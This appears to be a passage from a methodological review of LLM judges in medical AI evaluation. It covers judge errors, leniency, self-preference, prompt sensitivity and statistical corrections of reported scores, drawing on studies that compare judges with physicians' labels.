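Mistakes that the judge shares with the generator are more dangerous, because all of them raise the generator's score. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge from the same family accepts all 80 correct answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, because it makes the same mistakes. The judge agrees with the physicians on 90% of answers, with a kappa of 0.62, about the same as GPT-5.4 Mini's in MedQADE. Yet it rejects only half of the wrong answers (a specificity of 50%), and it puts the model's accuracy at 90% instead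 of 80%.

The 49-study review by Li and colleagues goes further and states that standard agreement metrics cannot distinguish accurate evaluation from shared ignorance. That is too strong when physicians have labeled the same answers. In the example, their labels expose all ten mistakes, and reporting specificity would reveal the problem despite the high overall agreement. The mistakes stay hidden if the only check is another LLM, or if the physicians miss them too. That may have happened with the oncologist who gave full marks for accuracy to a summary that put a tumor in a different lung than the oncologist's own summary did.

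The usual advice is to use a judge from a different company than the generator, but 27 of the 49 studies used only GPT models as judges. Using a different company's model reduces the risk that the judge and generator share false beliefs, but doesn't remove it, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. In the South African study, the LLMs tended to do well and badly on the same patients, most clearly when they came from the same company. This is only indirect evidence of shared false beliefs, because some of the overlap must come from cases that were hard for everyone or that the panel got wrong.

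## Controlled tests: what pushes a judge into error

An agreement study measures how often a judge and a physician differ, but it rarely shows why, because the answers vary in many ways at once. A controlled test changes one thing, such as a fact in the answer, the judge model or a word in the prompt, and keeps everything else the same. If the verdict changes, the cause is either that one thing or randomness in the judge's output.

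### Changing the facts in an answer

The simplest test compares a judge's scores for a harmless edit and a harmful one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used it in *DongYuan* to check the judge for their benchmark on digestive disorders, which combines traditional Chinese and Western medicine. They rewrote expert-validated answers in two ways. One version paraphrased the answer but kept every key medical term and causal link. The other was equally fluent but altered a key term or relation. A judge that responds to meaning should score the paraphrases high and the altered texts low.

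The judge, the open model Qwen3-32B, scored the altered answers 38.3% lower on average than the paraphrases. The drop was 47.0% on the scale for invented content but only 29.7% on the scale for clinical safety, where the edits introduced subtle contraindications. The team had set a drop of more than 40% as the sign of strong error discrimination, so the results fell short of that threshold overall and on safety, although the paper calls the judge sensitive.

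An average drop also does not show how many wrong answers the judge would accept. Suppose the paraphrases average 8 out of 10 and the unsafe versions 5.6, a drop of 30%. If the judge gave every unsafe answer about 5.6, a pass mark of 7 would reject them all. If it gave three in ten a 0 and the rest an 8, the same pass mark would accept 70% of them. Telling these judges apart requires separate counts of false acceptances and false rejections.

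Nananukul and Kejriwal report such counts for Claude Sonnet 5, and their results show how much the choice of test pairs matters. In one part of their study, models tried to reconstruct a hidden exam question from its answer options, and the judge decided whether the reconstruction matched the original in meaning. When tested on pairs with a known verdict, the judge accepted 119 of 120 full paraphrases and rejected all 156 random mismatches.

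The team also tried harder pairs, including short restatements of a question, short questions about a different fact, and reconstructions paired with the most similar other question. On 519 of these pairs, the judge had a sensitivity of 84%, rejecting about one true match in six, and a specificity of 96%. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled the harder pairs, so any mistakes it shared with the judge, also a Claude model, would not show up.

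### Errors that leave no trace in the text

A judge cannot catch an error that doesn't show in what it reads. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested this with AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated electronic health record. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies with one error each. Some multiplied or divided a dose of potassium or magnesium by ten, or kept the number and changed the unit from mEq to mg. Others used the wrong patient's record or skipped a laboratory test required before the order. Another 60 copies had a harmless edit, such as a trailing zero, to check that the judges reacted to the errors rather than to the editing.

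Six open-weight judges rated the correct and faulty runs separately. The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals it flags. A judge that flags 90% of the faulty runs and 80% of the correct ones scores only 0.10. The table shows the six judges' average when the prompt told them to examine each step.

| What the judge sees | Errors that leave the final answer unchanged | Errors that change the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
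|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The first figure in the top row has to be about zero because the judge receives the same text in both runs. The second figure does not have to be near zero, and it shows that, without the record, the judges could not tell a false final answer from a true one.

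The correct copies are needed to interpret this result. When the prompt asked for an overall assessment, judges that saw only the final answer missed just 11% of the twelve most dangerous errors, even though none of those errors changed the final answer. The judges were therefore flagging text that was identical in the correct runs.

Showing the judges the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it reduced their detection of wrongly reported values by 0.18. In these faulty runs, the reasoning can cite the false value, and a judge may trust the reasoning over the record. Medical training did not help either. MedGemma 27B did worse than Gemma 3 27B, the general model of the same size, and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

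The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory test, whereas the LLM judges combined with a rule-based checker caught 97% of the injected errors. The 97% probably overstates their performance, because the checker's rules cover patient identity, required tests, doses and reported values, which are mostly the same things the injected errors break.

Judges of written answers have a similar weakness. Fox and colleagues, cited by Ghafouri, found that judges of AI-written clinical notes detect added or altered content but perform near chance on omissions. A judge can see an altered dose in the note, but can notice a missing allergy only by checking the note against its source.

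### Changing the judge

Researchers can also keep the answers fixed and change the judge. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* had Qwen3-4B, the larger Qwen3-30B and GPT-5 judge the same 500 answers to questions about medical images. Qwen3-4B agreed with Qwen3-30B on 94.8% of the answers and with GPT-5 on 92.2%. The team had a human expert check Qwen3-4B's disagreements with GPT-5 instead of automatically counting them as mistakes.

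The three judges disagreed on 55 answers. The expert labeled all of these, all 35 answers that every judge had accepted, and a random 35 that every judge had rejected. GPT-5 alone rejected 27 of the 55, and the expert sided with the two Qwen models on 23 of those 27. For example, GPT-5 had rejected "no disease" as a paraphrase of "none".

| Judge | False acceptances (of 48 wrong answers) | False rejections (of 77 right answers) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
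|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 19 | 75% | 88% |
| Qwen3-30B | 12 | 3 | 96% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 34 | 56% | 96% |

Difficult cases make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full set, so the sample's specificities are too low as estimates for the full set. All three judges had rejected the remaining 375 answers, which the expert did not label. If those rejections were right, every judge's specificity on the full set was at least 97%. The sensitivities would stay the same, and GPT-5 would still have rejected nearly half of the acceptable answers.

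The team argues that false acceptances are worse, because they inflate the tested model's accuracy, while false rejections only make the estimate more conservative. By that rule GPT-5 would be the best of the three judges. The prompt required a one-word reply, so the test cannot show whether GPT-5 lacked the knowledge to see the equivalence or read the brief instruction more narrowly.

### Judges and missing information

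In the image study the largest model was the strictest judge, but newer models can also be too lenient. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, found this with four models from different companies. He deleted the second half of the patient's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had each model reply. A good reply should admit that information is missing, express uncertainty or ask a question. The same four models then judged all 200 replies, and two independent clinicians labeled 50 of them without seeing the judges' verdicts.

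The stricter clinician accepted 26 of the 50 replies and the more lenient one accepted 35. The table shows how many errors each of the four judges, and two ways of combining them, made when compared with each clinician.

| Judge or rule | Stricter clinician: false acceptances (of 24) | Stricter clinician: false rejections (of 26) | More lenient clinician: false acceptances (of 15) | More lenient clinician: false rejections (of 35) |
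|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| At least two of the four accept | 16 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| All four accept | 8 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

All four judges were clearly more permissive than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more permissive than the more lenient one. Part of the gap may therefore reflect differences in policy between clinicians. Afrasyab points out that one doctor may want to clarify before advising, while another gives conditional safety advice and acknowledges the uncertainty. The criterion's wording may also have encouraged leniency. A reply could pass by meeting any one of three conditions, so a literal judge might accept a single hedge in an otherwise overconfident answer.

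Adding judges did not bring the verdicts closer to the clinicians'. Accepting a reply when at least two judges did was about as lenient as using GPT-5.5 alone. Requiring all four to accept it halved the false acceptances by the stricter clinician's standard, but produced nine false rejections by the other's, more than any single judge. Combining judges can cancel out their random mistakes but not a leniency they share. Of the 31 replies that all four accepted, the stricter clinician rejected eight.

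Some of the cases are poor tests because the deletions were crude. The 50 labeled replies came from 33 shortened conversations. Afrasyab, a physician, reviewed the conversations and found that 24 broke off mid-word, 14 could still be answered, and seven were rewriting or administrative tasks that were not about uncertainty. When he looked only at the 28 replies to clinical questions that really lacked necessary information, the gap between the judges' average acceptance rate and that of the human majority, which included his own labels, widened from 21 to 29 points.

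The judges also agreed with one another on 88% of replies to questions that lacked necessary information, compared with 65% when the question could still be answered. They differed most from people on the questions that lacked information.

### Separating leniency from self-preference

Most MedQADE judges gave their own answers higher marks than outside judges did, which could reflect favoritism or general leniency. Afrasyab separates the two by also measuring how generous each judge is to other companies' models. GPT-5.5 accepted 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges accepted an average of 70% of them. GPT-5.5 was also about 5 points more generous than the other judges to the other three models' replies, so general leniency leaves about 11 points of the 16-point gap unexplained.

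The difference was enough to change the ranking. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, which placed it second of four. The other three judges put the rate at 30%, close to the worst. The evidence that judges generally prefer their own company's model is thin, however. For GPT-5.5 alone, the confidence interval includes zero. The pooled result has a p-value of 0.04, the lowest possible with this test, because the test compares the real pairing of judges and models with only 23 other possible pairings. Each company also supplied only one model, so a judge may have favored a familiar style rather than its own company.

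### Some risks are harder to judge than others

Judges can also be reliable on one kind of statement and unreliable on another in the same answer. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) had six small models answer 200 patient questions from K-QA. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5) then looked for six types of risky statement in the 1,200 replies and rated the severity of each from 0 to 5. They rated how much harm could follow if a patient acted on the statement, not whether it was true. The table shows the judges' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

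| Type of statement | Agreement on severity |
|---|---|
| Dosage | 0.71 |
| How urgently to seek care | 0.66 |
| Drugs not to combine | 0.62 |
| Instruction to start, stop or change a treatment | 0.53 |
| Overconfident claim | 0.31 |
| High-alert medication, such as insulin or warfarin | 0.19 |

Doshi's explanation is that the first four types have recognizable wording, such as a number followed by "mg", whereas the last two require clinical judgment. This fits dosage well, but it does not fully explain the last two types, because their rules need little medical knowledge. The rubric has a fixed list of high-alert drugs, and it counts a claim as overconfident only if no approved hedge, such as "may", appears in the same or the next sentence. The difficulty may lie in the exceptions. "Warfarin is a type of blood thinner" does not count as a high-alert mention, but "Do not take warfarin with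 this" does, so the judge must decide whether a sentence gives information or an instruction.

Rare labels may also lower alpha, as they do kappa. Even the 0.71 for dosage does not show that the judges are accurate, because the study has no clinicians' ratings to compare them with.

The overall risk score takes the highest severity among the six types, so one unreliable rating can determine it. Its alpha was 0.48.

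### Changing the prompt or repeating the run

A judge's strictness can depend on details of the prompt. Li and colleagues' review of 134 studies describes "ExaminerGPT", a grader for medical education that marked leniently until it was instructed to be stricter, and reports that even minor changes in wording can alter the distribution of scores. The effect is not always large, however. Ghafouri's judges received either a request for an overall assessment, an instruction to check each step or a clinical safety checklist. When they could see the whole run, their discrimination on errors that left the answer unchanged was 0.80, 0.81 and 0.83. Changing the evidence they received made far more difference than changing the instruction.

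Comparing raw scores before and after a rewording can mislead, because the scores also depend on which answers are in the sample. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from exam design to separate the two. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality, θ, and estimates it from all the marks the answer received. The probability that a judge gives the answer a mark of k or higher is

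P(mark ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (θ − β)))

Here β is the quality at which the judge is as likely to give a mark of k or higher as a lower one, and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes answers around that point. For an answer one unit above β, the probability of a mark of k or higher is 88% if α is 2 but only 62% if α is 0.5. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β, while θ stays the same for each answer.

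The team made three small changes to each prompt: typing errors in five words, extra line breaks, and synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. For each version, they measured how much hidden quality varied among answers with the same mark. They divided the standard deviation of this figure across the versions by its mean, and regarded a result below 0.10 as consistent. They also required a marginal reliability of at least 0.70, meaning that at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality reflects differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimate.

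None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o had an inconsistency score of 0.06 on the fluency of news summaries, compared with 0.60 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Judges of images were much less consistent than judges of text. More detailed instructions generally improved consistency on dialogues. The researchers also recommend having the judge reason first, but their results on this are mixed. Adding reasoning to the detailed instructions made GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-30B less consistent on all five criteria.

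The test used general tasks and models from 2024 and 2025, so its figures cannot be applied to a medical judge, but a developer could run the same test on one. The consistency measure can also miss a change in strictness. If a reworded prompt makes a judge one mark stricter with every answer, the spread of quality within each mark may hardly change. A developer who reports pass rates should therefore also count how many verdicts change between pass and fail when the prompt is reworded.

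Repeating an identical prompt, as the South African study of hospital diagnoses did, isolates the judge's randomness. Choi's team set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so most of the instability it measured probably came from the wording. A test that rewords the prompt at a higher temperature also needs repeated runs of each wording to separate random variation from sensitivity to wording.

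### Why constructed errors may be easier to catch

When researchers insert an error into an answer, they know the right verdict without asking a physician, as long as the edit does what it was meant to do. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted errors into medical answers and used GPT-5.6 Luna to confirm that each was of the intended type, could plausibly change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and fitted grammatically into the answer. It also used programmatic checks and a clinician's review. The LLM filter removes faulty test cases, but it may also remove real errors whose importance an LLM does not recognize, which are the ones a judge is most likely to miss.

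Real errors also come from the generator rather than a researcher. Any model familiar with the drug can spot a dose that a researcher changed from 0.5 mg to 5 mg, but the judge may make the same mistakes as the generator.

An error may also stand out more in an otherwise tidy run than in a confused one with several problems. Ghafouri inserted errors only into runs that had passed two checks, and 32 of the 34 correct runs with medication orders were scripted, not produced by an agent. But some constructed errors are harder to catch than real ones. For example, a correct answer with a single contraindication removed is harder to reject than a real answer that names the wrong disease.

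Constructed tests also contain far more errors than ordinary use. Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 6% of safe ones, roughly what Ghafouri's judges achieved with full evidence. If half the answers are unsafe, 93% of its warnings are correct. If only 50 in 1,000 are unsafe, it catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 57 safe answers, so most of its warnings are false.

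## How a judge's errors change the reported score

A benchmark usually reports the share of answers its judge accepted. That share is right only if the judge wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different scores for the same answers.

### Five judges and 500 French answers

In the French study by Belmadani and colleagues, a physician who specializes in diseases of the brain's blood vessels accepted 150 of 500 answers (30%) as equivalent to the reference. The 100 questions came from MediQAl. A second clinician checked only ten answers, so the true rate of agreement between the two could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

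Each judge received the question, the reference and the candidate answer, with instructions in English. The judges were told to count an answer as equivalent if it covers "the essential expected information", even with extra or missing details, as long as it would still be acceptable. They were told to reply with a 0 or a 1 and no explanation. The table compares five judges, including Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. Specificity and the share accepted are derived from the study's precision and recall.

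| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Correlation with the physician | Accuracy | Share accepted (physician: 30.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 32.0% | 95.7% | 45.1% | 0.38 | 76.6% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.0% | 90.0% | 52.6% | 0.39 | 76.2% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 56.0% | 86.9% | 60.0% | 0.45 | 77.6% | 26.0% |
| MedGemma 27B | 72.0% | 71.7% | 60.5% | 0.41 | 71.8% | 41.4% |
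| Phi-3.5-mini, untrained | 98.0% | 25.1% | 52.6% | 0.27 | 47.0% | 81.8% |

The first four judges are within six points of each other on accuracy, and none is far above the 70% that a judge would get by always answering "no". Yet the scores they would report for the same answers range from 12.6% to 41.4%. Both kinds of error lower accuracy, but wrong rejections lower the reported score while wrong acceptances raise it. GPT-5.1 made 117 errors, 102 wrong rejections and 15 wrong acceptances, so its reported score is 87 answers (17.4 points) too low. Qwen3-Next-80B made almost as many errors, 112, but they were more evenly split (66 and 46), so its reported score is only 4 points too low.

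Some of GPT-5.1's apparent strictness may come from the physician's leniency. One question asks how to perform an indirect laryngoscopy, an examination of the throat. The reference answer lists a mirror with a headlamp, and a nasofibroscope, which is a flexible camera passed through the nose. The physician accepted an answer that lists only the mirror and a light. The physician also accepted an answer from Gemma 3 4B that describes having the patient make sounds and using an otoscope, an instrument for looking into ears, because it indirectly covered the essential means. Another physician could reasonably have rejected both answers.

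Judges split in a similar way in *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Physicians marked 77% of the rubric criteria as met. GPT-5's figure was nearly 19 points lower, while the largest open models' figures were too high. The study also measured agreement separately on the criteria that physicians marked as not met, where the lenient judges did badly. That check matters because a judge can report the right total when its errors cancel out.

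### The same judge on different generators

Belmadani's team found that no judge performed equally well on all five generators. Each generator wrote 100 answers, so the counts in the next table are also percentages. The judges' counts are again calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Generator | Average length (characters) | Accepted by the physician | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Next-80B | MedGemma 27B | Phi-3.5-mini, untrained |
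|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1,620 | 37 | 22 | 33 | 38 | 65 | 94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,853 | 35 | 10 | 26 | 29 | 48 | 99 |
| MedGemma 4B | 1,909 | 34 | 12 | 24 | 30 | 48 | 98 |
| Llama 13B, fine-tuned on medical text | 121 | 29 | 9 | 7 | 20 | 26 | 68 |
| Qwen 4B, fine-tuned on medical text | 296 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 20 | 50 |

The physician accepted nearly twice as many answers from the fine-tuned Llama as from the fine-tuned Qwen, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored Qwen higher. GPT-5.1's reversal depends on a single answer and could be chance, but Llama's 14-point lead under the physician's labels has still disappeared.

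Belmadani and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 and Gemini tend to reject concise answers. Gemini's results for Llama, which wrote the shortest answers, fit this. Gemini accepted 24% of Llama's equivalent answers and 41% to 54% of those from the three generators that wrote long answers. GPT-5.1's results don't fit. It accepted 28% of Llama's equivalent answers, 29% of Gemma's and 26% of MedGemma's, although Gemma's and MedGemma's answers were about fifteen times as long as Llama's. The judge with the clearest difference by length is MedGemma 27B, which accepted 71% to 92% of the equivalent long answers but about half of the short ones. The two generators with short answers were also the two that the researchers had fine-tuned, so the study can't separate the effect of length from that of other features of their style.

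The evidence that Qwen3-Next-80B favors its own family is weaker than the paper implies. It had its highest F1 on the answers from Qwen3-4B, but so did GPT-5.1, MedGemma 27B and the untrained Phi. F1 tends to be higher when more of the answers are equivalent, and Qwen3-4B had the most.

### Training a small judge

Li and colleagues reviewed 49 studies and found only six that adapted their judges to medicine, and some of those only changed the prompt. Belmadani's team trained Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters that can run on modest hardware. Before training, it accepted almost any long answer.

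The training set had 184 examples. The physician labeled 100 answers from a medically adapted Qwen model to questions from a French site for medical students. The team added 42 non-equivalent examples by swapping answers between questions, and 42 equivalent ones by having GPT-4o paraphrase the reference answers.

The team first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to reproduce each example's label, over five passes through the data. They then trained it for two more passes with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model produced four replies to each example. A reply earned 1 point for the right label, lost 1 for the wrong one, and earned another 0.5 if it consisted of exactly 0 or 1. GRPO then made replies more likely if they scored above the average for their group of four.

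| Version of Phi-3.5-mini | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 | Correlation with the physician | Share accepted (physician: 30.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 98.0% | 25.1% | 47.0% | 52.6% | 0.27 | 81.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 91.3% | 38.3% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 0.30 | 70.6% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 63.3% | 74.9% | 71.4% | 57.1% | 0.36 | 36.6% |

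Training raised the judge's accuracy by 24.4 points and left its reported share 6.6 points from the physician's, closer than GPT-5.1's or Gemini's. Most of the gain came from answering "no" more often. The trained judge correctly rejected 174 more answers than the untrained one but correctly accepted 52 fewer. It is still only 1.4 points more accurate than a judge that always answers "no".

The gains in accuracy are statistically significant at each stage by McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that one version judged correctly and the other did not. The gains in F1 and correlation are not significant, but the bootstrap test used on them, as the paper describes it, could not have detected a gain of any size. It counts how often a resampled difference is at least as large as the observed one, which happens about half the time whatever the true effect, and all six of its p-values lie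 between 0.49 and 0.56. The more informative permutation test gives p-values of 0.13 for F1 and 0.11 for correlation between the untrained and final versions, so a real improvement is possible but unproven.

Accuracy varied with the training schedule. Reinforcement learning alone reached 54.0%, while reinforcement learning after only a brief period of supervised training reached 49.2%. However, the published counts show that the team compared these schedules on the same 500 answers it used for the final test, which favors the schedule that scored best.

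The paper also says that training made the judge less dependent on the generator, which is only partly true. The judge's lowest correlation with the physician on any generator rose from 0.07 to 0.27, but the gap between its best and worst F1 widened from 13 to 17 points. The trained judge accepted only 31% of Llama's equivalent answers, compared with 69% to 81% for the long-winded generators. It also reversed the order of the two fine-tuned generators, by 11 to 12.

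### Correcting the reported share

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, its reported share can be converted into an estimate of the true one. The judge accepts some of the truly equivalent answers and some of the others:

reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

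Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. For GPT-5.1 in the French study, the numerator is 0.126 + 0.957 − 1 = 0.083 and the denominator is 0.320 + 0.957 − 1 = 0.277, so the true share is 0.083 / 0.277, or 30%. This matches the physician's figure exactly because both error rates come from the same 500 answers. In practice, a developer would estimate the error rates from a smaller labeled set, so the result would be less precise.

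The equation also shows that a judge's bias depends on the quality of the model it scores. With the error rates above, MedGemma 27B overrates models whose true share is below about 50% and underrates those above that level. GPT-5.1 underrates every model whose true share is above about 6%.

The judge's errors also shrink the reported differences between models. If the judge's error rates are the same for two models, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, called Youden's J. GPT-5.1's J is 0.277, so a true improvement of 10 points would be reported as 2.8 points.

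*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a related pattern in general benchmarks, where each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones. Judges overstated accuracy most for models from their own provider or family, which are more likely to share their mistakes. The study recommends measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it scores.

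### How a ranking reverses

The correction fails if a developer uses the same sensitivity and specificity for every model when the judge's actual values differ between models. Suppose model X answers 50% of questions correctly and model Y answers 40%. X writes terse answers, on which the judge has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.95. Y writes fuller answers, on which the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The table also shows a shared correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity on both models' pooled answers (0.633 and 0.923).

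| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 50% | 40% |
| Share the judge reports | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 27.5% | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 38% |
| After the shared correction | 36% | 54% |
| After each model's own correction | 50% | 40% |

The weaker model leads by 10.5 points in the raw scores, and the shared correction increases its lead to 19 points. The correction divides by J, which is less than 1, so it magnifies any difference the judge's bias has created.

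The French data show the same pattern. Correcting GPT-5.1's scores for the two fine-tuned generators with its overall error rates gives 17% for Llama and 21% for Qwen, but the physician accepted 29% of Llama's answers and 15% of Qwen's. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall error rates, Llama's corrected share is −9%, which is impossible.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a general benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as judge, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's, and after the shared correction it was 33.0 points lower (95% interval: 19 to 49 points lower). The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

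Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and treating a clear difference in J as a warning against a shared correction. But a shared correction can mislead even when the difference is small. On the mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the difference in J was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

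### How many expert labels a correction needs

The remedy is to label some answers from every generator, and the number of labels needed depends on the correction method. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's score without using sensitivity or specificity. A physician labels a random sample of the answers, and PPI adds the average difference between physician and judge on that sample to the share of all answers the judge accepts. If GPT-5.1 accepts 12.6% of all the answers, and in a random 100 the physician accepts 30 and GPT-5.1 accepts 13, the estimate is 12.6 + (30 − 13) = 29.6%. PPI++, a refinement, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they correlate weakly with the physician's.

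Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that PPI gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the samples are large. Lee and colleagues still prefer the older formula because, unlike PPI, it works even if the share of correct answers differs between the labeled answers and the new ones. This helps a developer who wants to reuse old labels, but only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new generator's answers, which the French results make doubtful.

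The next table shows approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, from applying the two teams' variance formulas to the French judges. The calculations assume that the true share is 30%, that a physician has labeled 200 random answers, and that the judge has scored a very large number of answers.

| Judge | Physician's labels alone | With the Rogan–Gladen formula | With PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
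| GPT-5.1 | ±6.4 | ±15.3 | ±5.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | ±6.4 | ±12.7 | ±5.7 |
| Hypothetical judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity | ±6.4 | ±3.4 | ±3.0 |

With either real judge, the older formula gives a much less precise result than averaging the physician's labels alone. PPI++ is more precise than the labels alone, but hardly enough to justify the extra work. The hypothetical judge roughly halves the margin of error.

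The result by Lee's team implies that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan–Gladen correction can beat the same number of human labels only if both rates are above about 85%. Just above that level, it beats them only for models that are right about half the time. At 90%, it beats them for models that are right between 17% and 83% of the time. None of seven recent judges met the condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' replies, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

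Lee's team also gives an example in which a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 reports a share of 30%, and about 200 labels are enough for a 95% interval narrower than 10 points. This case is favorable because the corrected share is 0 and the interval can't extend below 0. If the same judge reported 50%, the same formula would give an interval about 21 points wide.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how many human ratings a judge can replace. The number depends on ρ², the square of the correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ones. Matching the precision of n human ratings takes at least n × (1 − ρ²) human ratings, however many answers the judge scores. With a ρ² of 0.70, 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge ratings are as precise as 200 human ratings. For the French judges, ρ² is much lower, at 0.20 for Qwen3-Next-80B and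 0.15 for GPT-5.1. Matching the precision of 200 physician labels would therefore still take at least 160 physician labels with Qwen3-Next-80B and 171 with GPT-5.1.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) derives rules of thumb from simulations. A judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using if it is below 0.2. By that rule, Qwen3-Next-80B is borderline and every other French judge fails. Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 randomly chosen human labels for each system being compared, and correcting the scores even if the judge agrees closely with people. In simulations of yes-or-no verdicts, uncorrected scores from a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a false difference between equal systems about 37% of the time, compared with the intended 5%.

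A judge can agree with people on most answers and still consistently favor one system. In one of Arawjo's constructed examples, the more concise of two versions is better, but the judge favors long answers. Its raw scores show no difference between the versions, even though its intraclass correlation with the human ratings is high, at 0.83. A correction based on 15 human labels per version recovers most of the improvement.

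Choosing which answers to label can reduce the cost of checking a judge. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws several random subsets and labels the one on which the judge's agreement with other LLMs is closest to its agreement with them on the whole set. Across 15 datasets, this cut the number of labels needed by 32.5%, and it saved an estimated $1,041.67 on one medical dataset. The method estimates how well a judge agrees with people, not the share of correct answers. It also assumes that a subset that is representative of the judge's agreement with other LLMs is representative of its agreement with physicians.

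Labels used to train a judge or adjust its prompt cannot be reused to correct its scores. Repeating the French experiment and correcting the trained Phi's scores for all five generators would therefore require at least 150 physician labels, by Arawjo's minimum, in addition to the 100 used for training.
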